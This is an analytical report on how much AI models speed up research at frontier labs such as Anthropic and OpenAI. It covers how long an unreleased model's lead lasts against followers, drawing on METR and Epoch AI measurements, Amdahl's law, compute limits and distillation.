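The share of code that a model writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If an engineer used to write a program in a day and now spends a day checking one that Claude wrote, Claude's share has gone from zero to 100% and the engineer is no faster. The amount of code engineers produce is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it ignores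 quality. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a later company study in which engineers made about five times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) as six months earlier. The study includes a similar warning.

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's share of its research, using a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human involvement. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5.

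To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader chose the level. A grader from the same model family may be too generous to Claude, but small grading errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The more serious limitation is that the index does not record how long tasks take. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if those tasks were quick, or if supervising Claude took as long as doing them.

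OpenAI's main claim is similar. In September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A system that often needs help can still save a lot of time, but a description of its abilities doesn't show how much.

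### Results on single tasks

The 52-fold figure comes from the small-model training test mentioned earlier, which Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude rewrites the training code, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

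The 52-fold speedup is in how fast the finished code runs, not in how fast a researcher works, and it depends heavily on how wasteful the code was to begin with. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speedup. A lab's actual training software has much less waste left to remove, because experts have worked on it for years. The test is useful for comparing models, and it shows that they have become much better at this sort of engineering.

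Other examples do measure time. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and a brief description. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of progress. Kwa, a METR researcher whose estimates appear below, borrows the term "Cadillac tasks" from the economist Tom Cunningham for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. The time saved on such work is always greater than its value.

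Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, showed Claude only what came before, and had another Claude judge whether its next step was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

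Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in July 2026, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Opus 4.8 was weaker than the best private models of the time. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own finding that Claude is much better at running experiments than at choosing them.

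### Why gains on tasks shrink

Suppose a research project takes 20 days. The researcher spends 10 of them writing and fixing code and the other 10 planning, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the coding takes two days and the whole project takes 12, so the project is finished only about 1.67 times as fast.

In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by

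$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of research time and a model makes it 5 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.67 times faster. Doubling the coding speed to 10 times would raise the overall speedup only to 1.82, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2. A private model that is much better at coding may therefore add little to a lab's speed if the public model has already made coding fast. It will add more if it can also take over some of the planning and interpretation.

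Human attention is one part of AI research that has not sped up. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. If a new model worked twice as fast but needed the same amount of human input, a session would be only 10% shorter. The waiting matters less when an employee is busy with several other agents, but then the employee's attention limits the work. A model that needed less human input might help more than a faster one. The share of interactive sessions that employees spend setting up and supervising agents also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

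### What each researcher gets done

Most estimates of output per researcher come from asking the researchers. *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, quotes a thread about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, employees with access to the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

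These polls asked different groups in different ways, and the October figure comes partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

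People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa, 2026). The trial tested models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, so its measurement of speed is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic cites METR's research on this point and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4 times.

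METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer models, because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. It surveyed engineers and researchers instead, and they reported roughly twofold gains. The refusals are weak evidence that the tools had become useful. They also make any later trial harder to interpret, since the developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up.

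Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working backwards from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. He treats research as a product of two inputs, code and everything else, and assumes that each took half of a researcher's time before AI. If code increases by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, a researcher's output rises by

$$M^{0.5} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

This is more than the maximum of 2 that Amdahl's law allows when coding is half of the work. The two formulas give different results because Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. On that assumption, a researcher who could code instantly would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much, so the ratio of code to other work must have risen. They may be using code in place of other work, for example by running a quick experiment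 where they would once have thought for longer. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about how easily code could replace other work, and the result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91.

The extra code may also be worth less. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Some of the code may hardly be useful, and some researchers may write it because coding with AI is fun. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. The estimate is still better than a poll, because it starts from something Anthropic counted and readers can inspect its assumptions.

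### The limit set by computing power

A lab tests most of its ideas by training models, and faster programming does not shorten a two-week training run. If all of a lab's chips are busy, researchers who finish their code sooner wait longer for their turn. AI can reduce the need for chips, though not remove it, by cancelling hopeless experiments early or making the training code more efficient.

Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to allow for this. If *U* is the increase in output per researcher and *C* the increase in computing power, research as a whole goes faster by

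$$U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

With the same number of chips, Kwa's 2.83-fold increase in output per researcher would make research 1.77 times as fast overall, and his central estimate of 2.5 would make it about 1.66 times as fast. Each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the speed of the lab's research. These results depend heavily on the exponents, which are a guess.

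Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which by the same formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. Switching from a public model with a speedup of 1.3 to a private one with 1.5 makes research only about 1.15 times as fast. A lab that can buy many more chips than its rival may therefore gain more from them than from a better private model. But a model can also use chips that would otherwise be idle at night. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

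### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

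The team mainly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes had been more important in late 2025.

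Attributing 80% of a 1.9x acceleration to AI gives an AI speedup of about 1.7x. Kwa's central estimate, adjusted for computing power, is almost the same. This agreement is only somewhat encouraging, because both estimates use Anthropic's data, they cover different periods (spring for Kwa's, autumn for METR's), and they have different starting points. Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speedup compared with no AI is probably somewhat higher than METR's comparison implies.

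The result also depends on the method. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other labs do.

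Anthropic's index and Epoch's original do not show the same acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more for AI research. This is sensible for predicting a feedback loop, but the 1.9 may then describe progress in coding better than progress in general.

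METR acknowledges other weaknesses, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the measurement could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of its smaller models, to 1.9. Anthropic finished training three such models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,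 in which AI systems design their own successors.) Such an outsider would have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic's own staff, and thought it smaller.

Anthropic's published statements were more cautious than METR's. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of its pace. In August, it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least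 1.5, according to thezvi.

The summary "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible for an estimate just under two, but misleading, because a reader could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

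Readers have to take much of METR's report on trust as well. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly by how much. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding slightly more credible.

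OpenAI credits AI with much less of its progress than Anthropic does. In an essay on measuring the pace of AI, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, the skill that pretraining develops. The figures improve steeply in 2026. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The difference between the companies may be real, but it may also reflect what they measured, because OpenAI's figures leave out the later stages of training, where a lab can use AI for a lot of the data and grading. Either way, Anthropic's 80% is not a reliable estimate for other labs.

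### What exclusive use adds

Even if AI makes Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast, Anthropic's advantage over a competitor with the best public model is only the extra speed that its unreleased model provides over the public one.

In the earlier hypothetical, with speedups of 1.5 and 1.3, the leader gained 0.7 months of unaided research over the 3.5 months of the Mythos gap. Counting the leader's whole speedup as an advantage would give 1.75 months, which is two and a half times too much. To find out how long the follower needs to do the same extra work, one divides by the follower's speed:

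$$\frac{g\,(s_L - s_F)}{s_F} = \frac{3.5 \times 0.2}{1.3} \approx 0.54 \text{ months}$$

That is about 16 days. Other assumed speedups give quite different results over the same 3.5 months:

| Speedup with private model | Speedup with public model | Extra work at the unaided pace | Extra work at the follower's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.70 months | 0.54 months |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.35 months | 0.18 months |
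| 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.70 months | 0.47 months |
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.40 months | 1.08 months |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.25 months | 3.50 months |

A leader with a speedup of 2 gains very little if the public model gives 1.9.

METR's estimate allows a rough guess at the real difference. Suppose the speedup from AI at Anthropic rose steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 1.7 a year later, and that a follower with public models is 3.5 months behind on the same path. The follower's speedup would then be about 1.5, and the work Anthropic did in 3.5 months of private use would take the follower about two weeks longer. But METR thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration in late 2025, so the rise was probably steeper in 2026. If all of it came in the last six months, the follower's speedup would be about 1.3, and the same work would take it a little over a month longer.

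The staff polls suggest a larger number. Employees reported twice as much output with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5. If that ratio is right, then by Greenblatt's formula research with the newer model is about 1.46 times as fast, and 3.5 months of exclusive use would gain a lab about 1.6 months on a follower with a model like Mythos 5. The 1.6 months is best treated as a high estimate. The ratio is too high if employees exaggerated more about the newer model than about Mythos 5, and they probably did. By the same formula, a real twelvefold gain per researcher would make research almost four times as fast, well above METR's range. Employees had also had more practice with AI by October, which may explain some of the increase.

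On this evidence, one period of private use like the Mythos case probably gains a leader between two weeks and two months on a competitor that relies on public models. That is useful but not decisive by itself, and it doesn't settle whether such gains add up over several generations of models. In July 2026, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill introduced a paper on METR's site that models whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research could sustain itself.

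The range is too low for a small lab doing work that Claude Fable 5 refuses to help with, and too high for a rival such as OpenAI, which has strong private models of its own.

### How to measure the difference directly

Anthropic supplied nearly all of these numbers, including the code share, the 52-fold test, the research index and the polls. Even METR's independent analysis used Anthropic's data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Much of what they release compares work done with AI to work done without it. Measuring the advantage of a private model requires comparing it with a released one, which a lab could do quite easily.

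To measure the speedup, a lab could randomly assign its real research tasks to two groups. Researchers in one group would use the lab's best private model, and those in the other would use the best model sold to the public, with the filters that outside customers face. Both groups would get the same amount of computing power. Outside researchers who did not know which model had been used would judge the results, and the lab would record how long each task took to produce an acceptable result. A third group could use the public model without filters, to separate the effect of a weaker model from the effect of the filters.

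Nobody would have to work without AI, so this trial would avoid much of the difficulty that kept METR from repeating its 2025 experiment. It would need many tasks because research tasks vary widely in length. For example, if a typical task takes from a third of the average time to three times the average, a trial would need roughly 1,500 to 2,000 tasks to have a good chance of detecting a 15% difference in speed. Anthropic drew 15,000 tasks from one month's records for its index, so a large lab has enough.

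Such a trial would still miss some of the advantage. Researchers in the public-model group would use software and training data that the private model had already improved, so the two groups would differ less than two separate companies would. A trial of individual tasks also cannot show what happens when the whole lab speeds up at once and everyone competes for the same chips or few reviewers. An embedded evaluator could reduce the first problem by giving the public-model group an older copy of the codebase. Addressing the second would require comparing whole teams over several months, each with a fixed share of the lab's chips.

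## Whether the lead grows or followers catch up

A leader probably gains two weeks to two months from 3.5 months of private use, but that gain may not last. If a competitor makes up the time before the next private model arrives, the lead stays about the same. Otherwise, the lead grows with every generation.

### A simple model of the gap

Let *G* be the leader's distance ahead of a follower, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compounding widens the gap and catch-up narrows it. The simplest assumption is that both effects are proportional to the gap, because a leader that is further ahead gets more exclusive help from its model, and a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Then

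$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (k - c)\,G, \qquad G(t) = G_0\,e^{(k-c)t}$$

where *k* is the monthly rate of compounding from private use and *c* the monthly rate of catch-up. Releasing the model lowers *k*, because followers get much of the research help that only the leader's staff had before. It also raises *c*, because followers can train on the model's answers and study what it can do.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. Epoch AI reports that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

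If *k* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.10, a five-point lead shrinks to 2.7 points in a year. If *k* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05, the lead grows to 16.6 points in the same time, or about 14 months of progress at the recent pace.

These rates are only illustrations, but the estimate of two weeks to two months offers a rough check on them. At a gap of five points, a *k* of 0.05 means the leader gains about three weeks in 3.5 months, which is within the range. A *k* of 0.15 means a gain of about two and a quarter months, slightly above it. A runaway lead therefore requires both that the value of private use be near the high end of the estimate or above it, and that followers catch up slowly.

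Private use might instead add a steady amount to the lead, however large the lead already is. If the leader gains *a* months of lead every month, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = a - cG$$

with *G* now in months, and the lead settles at *a*/*c*. The same range of estimates puts *a* between 0.14 and 0.57. With a *c* of 0.10, the lead would level off somewhere between 1.4 and 5.7 months. In this version a private model gives the leader a lasting advantage of limited size. It seems closer to the truth while models mainly speed up coding, since Amdahl's law limits what a still better coder can add. The runaway version becomes more plausible once models take over the choice of experiments.

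Neither equation allows a follower to overtake, which happens often in practice.

### How followers catch up

Followers can distil the leader's model only once they can use it. By then the leader has probably already replaced it, which limits how far distillation can help followers catch up.

The leading labs complained about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

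Outsiders could not check Anthropic's attribution, and the company had an interest in it because it used the case to argue for chip export controls. It is also hard to judge how much the labs gained from the number of exchanges alone. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a pretraining run. But a few hundred thousand good examples can make a real difference in post-training.

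The labs' scores don't rise with the number of exchanges either. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges, but its M3 model scored only 147.8 on the index in June, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had scored 149.2 in April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.0. MiniMax might have scored even lower without Claude, but something other than copying must explain why the other two labs scored higher.

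Distillation probably works less well for abilities that the leading labs block. British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, on exploiting software flaws. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the model beat an earlier open-weight rival but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and the site's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible, because a follower cannot copy answers that a filter withholds. On the general index, Kimi K3 was only about five points behind the best public model. But tuning a model for well-known tests would also produce a small gap on the index and a large one on exploiting software flaws, without any copying.

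Followers also learn from published research, so a leader benefits from keeping its methods secret. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their best models, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have described their methods in some detail. A secretive leader can learn from its followers' publications without revealing its own methods. This advantage would shrink if the followers also stopped publishing.

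Sometimes followers only need to know that something is possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but that DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users, so followers could not simply collect it, but they knew that the approach worked. Such knowledge is hard to contain, partly because labs like to announce their successes. For example, OpenAI announced its mathematical olympiad result months before it planned to sell the model.

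Employees who change jobs take what they know with them, including which ideas failed. Keeping a model internal does not stop this, although a lab can limit what each employee knows. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in 2024.

Meta is a more recent example. Its Llama 4 Maverick came out 11.6 points behind the frontier in April 2025, and Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in mid-2025. A year after Maverick, its Muse Spark was 6.0 points behind. In the simple model, that is a net closing rate of about 5% a month, the same as in the shrinking case above. Hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Meta also spent heavily on chips. Llama 4 was also an unusually weak starting point, since Meta had been only a point behind in July 2024.

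Theft is different, because it becomes more valuable as the internal gap widens. Someone who steals an internal model's weights gets the leader's current research tool, not an older model that the leader has already replaced. A single theft could suddenly erase the value of years of secrecy, though the thief would still need enough chips to run the model and people able to build on it. Hiding a model's existence can make theft less likely, but not by much if thousands of the lab's own agents run on the same servers.

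### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent leading closed model that the best open model plausibly matched, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled test scores. That is a generous standard, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must actually have the higher score.

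The average distance was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are about 21 months apart, so the rise from 7 to 8 points implies that *k* exceeded *c* by less than 1% a month. Compounding and catch-up have almost cancelled out for open models, and the small difference is within the margin of error.

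A lag in months can hide a recent jump by the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which analyzed a different index, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60 on that index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The lag measures how long ago closed labs were at GLM-5.2's level, but it doesn't predict how long the remaining nine points will take.

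The lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts open models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so followers had gained ground.

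AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of cybersecurity tests. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

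Open models also affect *k*, because a follower can use them for its own research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If so, a small lab that Fable 5 refuses to help can still get much of that help from a model it runs itself.

Followers can catch up with an older model using much less computing than it took to train. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5's score eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the training computation, on Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after five months, also with about a seventh of the computation. The DeepSeek example implies that the computing needed to match a given model falls about 15-fold a year, and the Alibaba example implies an even faster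 fall. Both rates are much faster than the threefold yearly improvement that Stix and colleagues assume for algorithms in general.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a rate, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The estimates also exclude failed experiments and the computing used to produce any answers that the followers copied. Still, they help explain why a lab with few chips can stay within a year of the frontier.

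The results for individual labs are less reassuring for followers. The table shows how many points each lab's best released model was behind the best from any lab, calculated from scores Epoch AI lists.

| Lab | End of July 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 4.5 | 0 |
| Google | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| Moonshot | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 8.1 |
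| Alibaba | 2.7 | 8.9 |

Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, the median gap rose from about four points to about eight. Four of the six other labs fell further behind, while Meta and Moonshot gained. One would expect this pattern if the top two labs were benefiting from compounding, but also if they had simply bought more chips.

The gaps also depend on the date chosen. Alibaba released a better model two days after the end of July 2026, which reduced its gap to about six points, and Google had released only smaller models since February. Each score is also uncertain by a few points. The table is a reason to take the idea of a widening lead seriously, but fitting a growth rate to it would be rash.

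### How often the leading lab has changed

According to Epoch AI, 17 models in turn held the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Before that, GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. Many of the 17 replaced a model from the same lab, so the top lab changed less often than the top model.

In the later edition of Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from one lab to another ten times up to September 2026. Anthropic took it from OpenAI in February 2024 and again that June, and OpenAI won it back both times. Google took the lead in the spring of 2025 and again in late autumn, and each time OpenAI retook it within about a month. Anthropic took the lead again with Fable 5 in June 2026 and held it until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

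An earlier edition also gives ten changes, because two differences cancel out. In that edition, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both set records on 5 February 2026, which adds two changes, and Fable 5 falls just short of the record in June, which removes two.

Leads are often tiny. In the later edition, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress and well within the margin of error. Which lab leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index, so by that measure OpenAI had not retaken the sole lead.

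The lab with the top score changed ten times in two and a half years, which is good evidence that no lab has yet turned a lead in released models into a permanent one. But OpenAI held the top score for almost three quarters of that time and never went more than about three months without it. Anthropic and Google were the only other labs to hold it.

### Why released models cannot settle the question

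All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but compounding depends on the lead between internal models. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low, because leading labs do not always release their most capable models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general score, and one edition of the data lists an early version of Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google mathematics system without scores.

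The Mythos case shows that public rankings can be misleading about which lab is ahead. On 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview widely, OpenAI held the public record with a score of 156.2. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5 later proved, Anthropic was more than six points, or over five months, ahead of any model on the market. Anthropic did not take the public record until June.

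However, OpenAI had unreleased models of its own at the time. It released GPT-5.4 Pro nine days later and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and its staff had presumably used both before their release. Anthropic's internal lead over OpenAI that February could have been several months or nothing.

Changes in release policy can also hide a trend. If an open-weight lab stays four months behind the best public model while the leader goes from keeping its models internal for one month to four, the real gap grows from five months to eight, but the public lag stays at four. Conversely, if a leader starts releasing sooner, followers can seem to fall behind although nothing inside the labs has changed.

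A better comparison would use the dates when each lab's best internal model reached a given score. METR has seen such scores at Anthropic, but measuring a lead requires scores from at least two labs. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could compare these dates without revealing how either company trains its models.

### What economic theory predicts

Economists have asked the same question about research races between ordinary companies. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, study whether the leader or the laggard works harder when two firms' positions depend partly on effort and partly on chance. They find several effects, one of which is that the race tends to move towards whichever position gives the two firms the greater combined profit.

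A made-up example helps explain why. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn 10 each, but a clear leader would earn 30 and its follower 2. Staying ahead is worth 20 to the leader and catching up is worth only 8 to the follower, so the leader has more reason to invest and the gap tends to grow. Now suppose equally advanced firms earn 15 each, a leader 20 and a follower 4. Staying ahead is then worth only 5 to the leader and catching up is worth 11 to the follower, so the follower has more reason to invest.

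In general, if $\pi_L$, $\pi_F$ and $\pi_E$ are the profits of a leader, a follower and a firm that is level with its rival, the leader has the stronger incentive when

$$\pi_L - \pi_E > \pi_E - \pi_F, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi_L + \pi_F > 2\pi_E$$

This condition often holds when equally matched firms cut prices and erode each other's profits. Prices in 2026 only partly fit that pattern. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for its previous model, matching Fable 5's list price. The two roughly equal labs had therefore not started a price war over tokens, although Astra completed tasks for about 40% of what Fable 5.1 cost.

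If staying level with each other remains this profitable, OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to pull ahead than fiercer rivals would under the theory. The labs behind them face cheap open models and have a strong reason to catch up. Incentives alone therefore favour a close race at the top, and perhaps more effort from followers who can afford it.

In Budd and colleagues' theory, a firm moves ahead by working harder. But a leader that uses a private AI model for research gets more from the same effort, so it could pull away from a follower that tries just as hard. The theory also assumes that both firms know who is ahead, which labs with secret models may not know.

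### Whether automated research would widen leads

More automation produces a runaway lead only if each improvement in a model speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. If each equal-sized improvement takes 12% more work than the last, progress slows when each one makes research 8% faster and accelerates when each one makes it 15% faster. The paper that Cunningham and Whitfill introduced in July 2026 models this kind of feedback, but nobody has measured it well enough to say whether the labs meet the condition.

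Faster progress can also widen a lead in points without lengthening it in months. If two labs follow the same path four months apart, at 14 points a year, the follower is 4.7 points behind. If both speed up to 28 points a year, the follower is 9.3 points behind but still reaches each level four months after the leader. This may already be starting, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. A larger gap in points would give the leader better products and a better research tool, even if followers took no longer to reach each level after the leader did.

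Computing power limits how much a private model can add. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, which Kwa used, a lab with twice as many chips as its rival does research about 1.37 times as fast. To keep up, the rival would need a private model that made each researcher about 1.76 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported that their output doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Even if they were right, a competitor could offset that advantage with 2.3 times as many chips.

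This limit matters more as agents replace people. Agents need chips to run, as do their experiments, so a lab short of computing power would also be short of researchers. A leader with both the best private model and the most chips would be very hard to catch.

Sales of models help to pay for those chips, however, so release can strengthen the leader as well as its followers.

Having the most computing power has not been enough to guarantee a lead so far. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. The two models came out a month apart in 2025, and Grok 4 scored about three points lower.

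## Whether leading labs use their lead for safety

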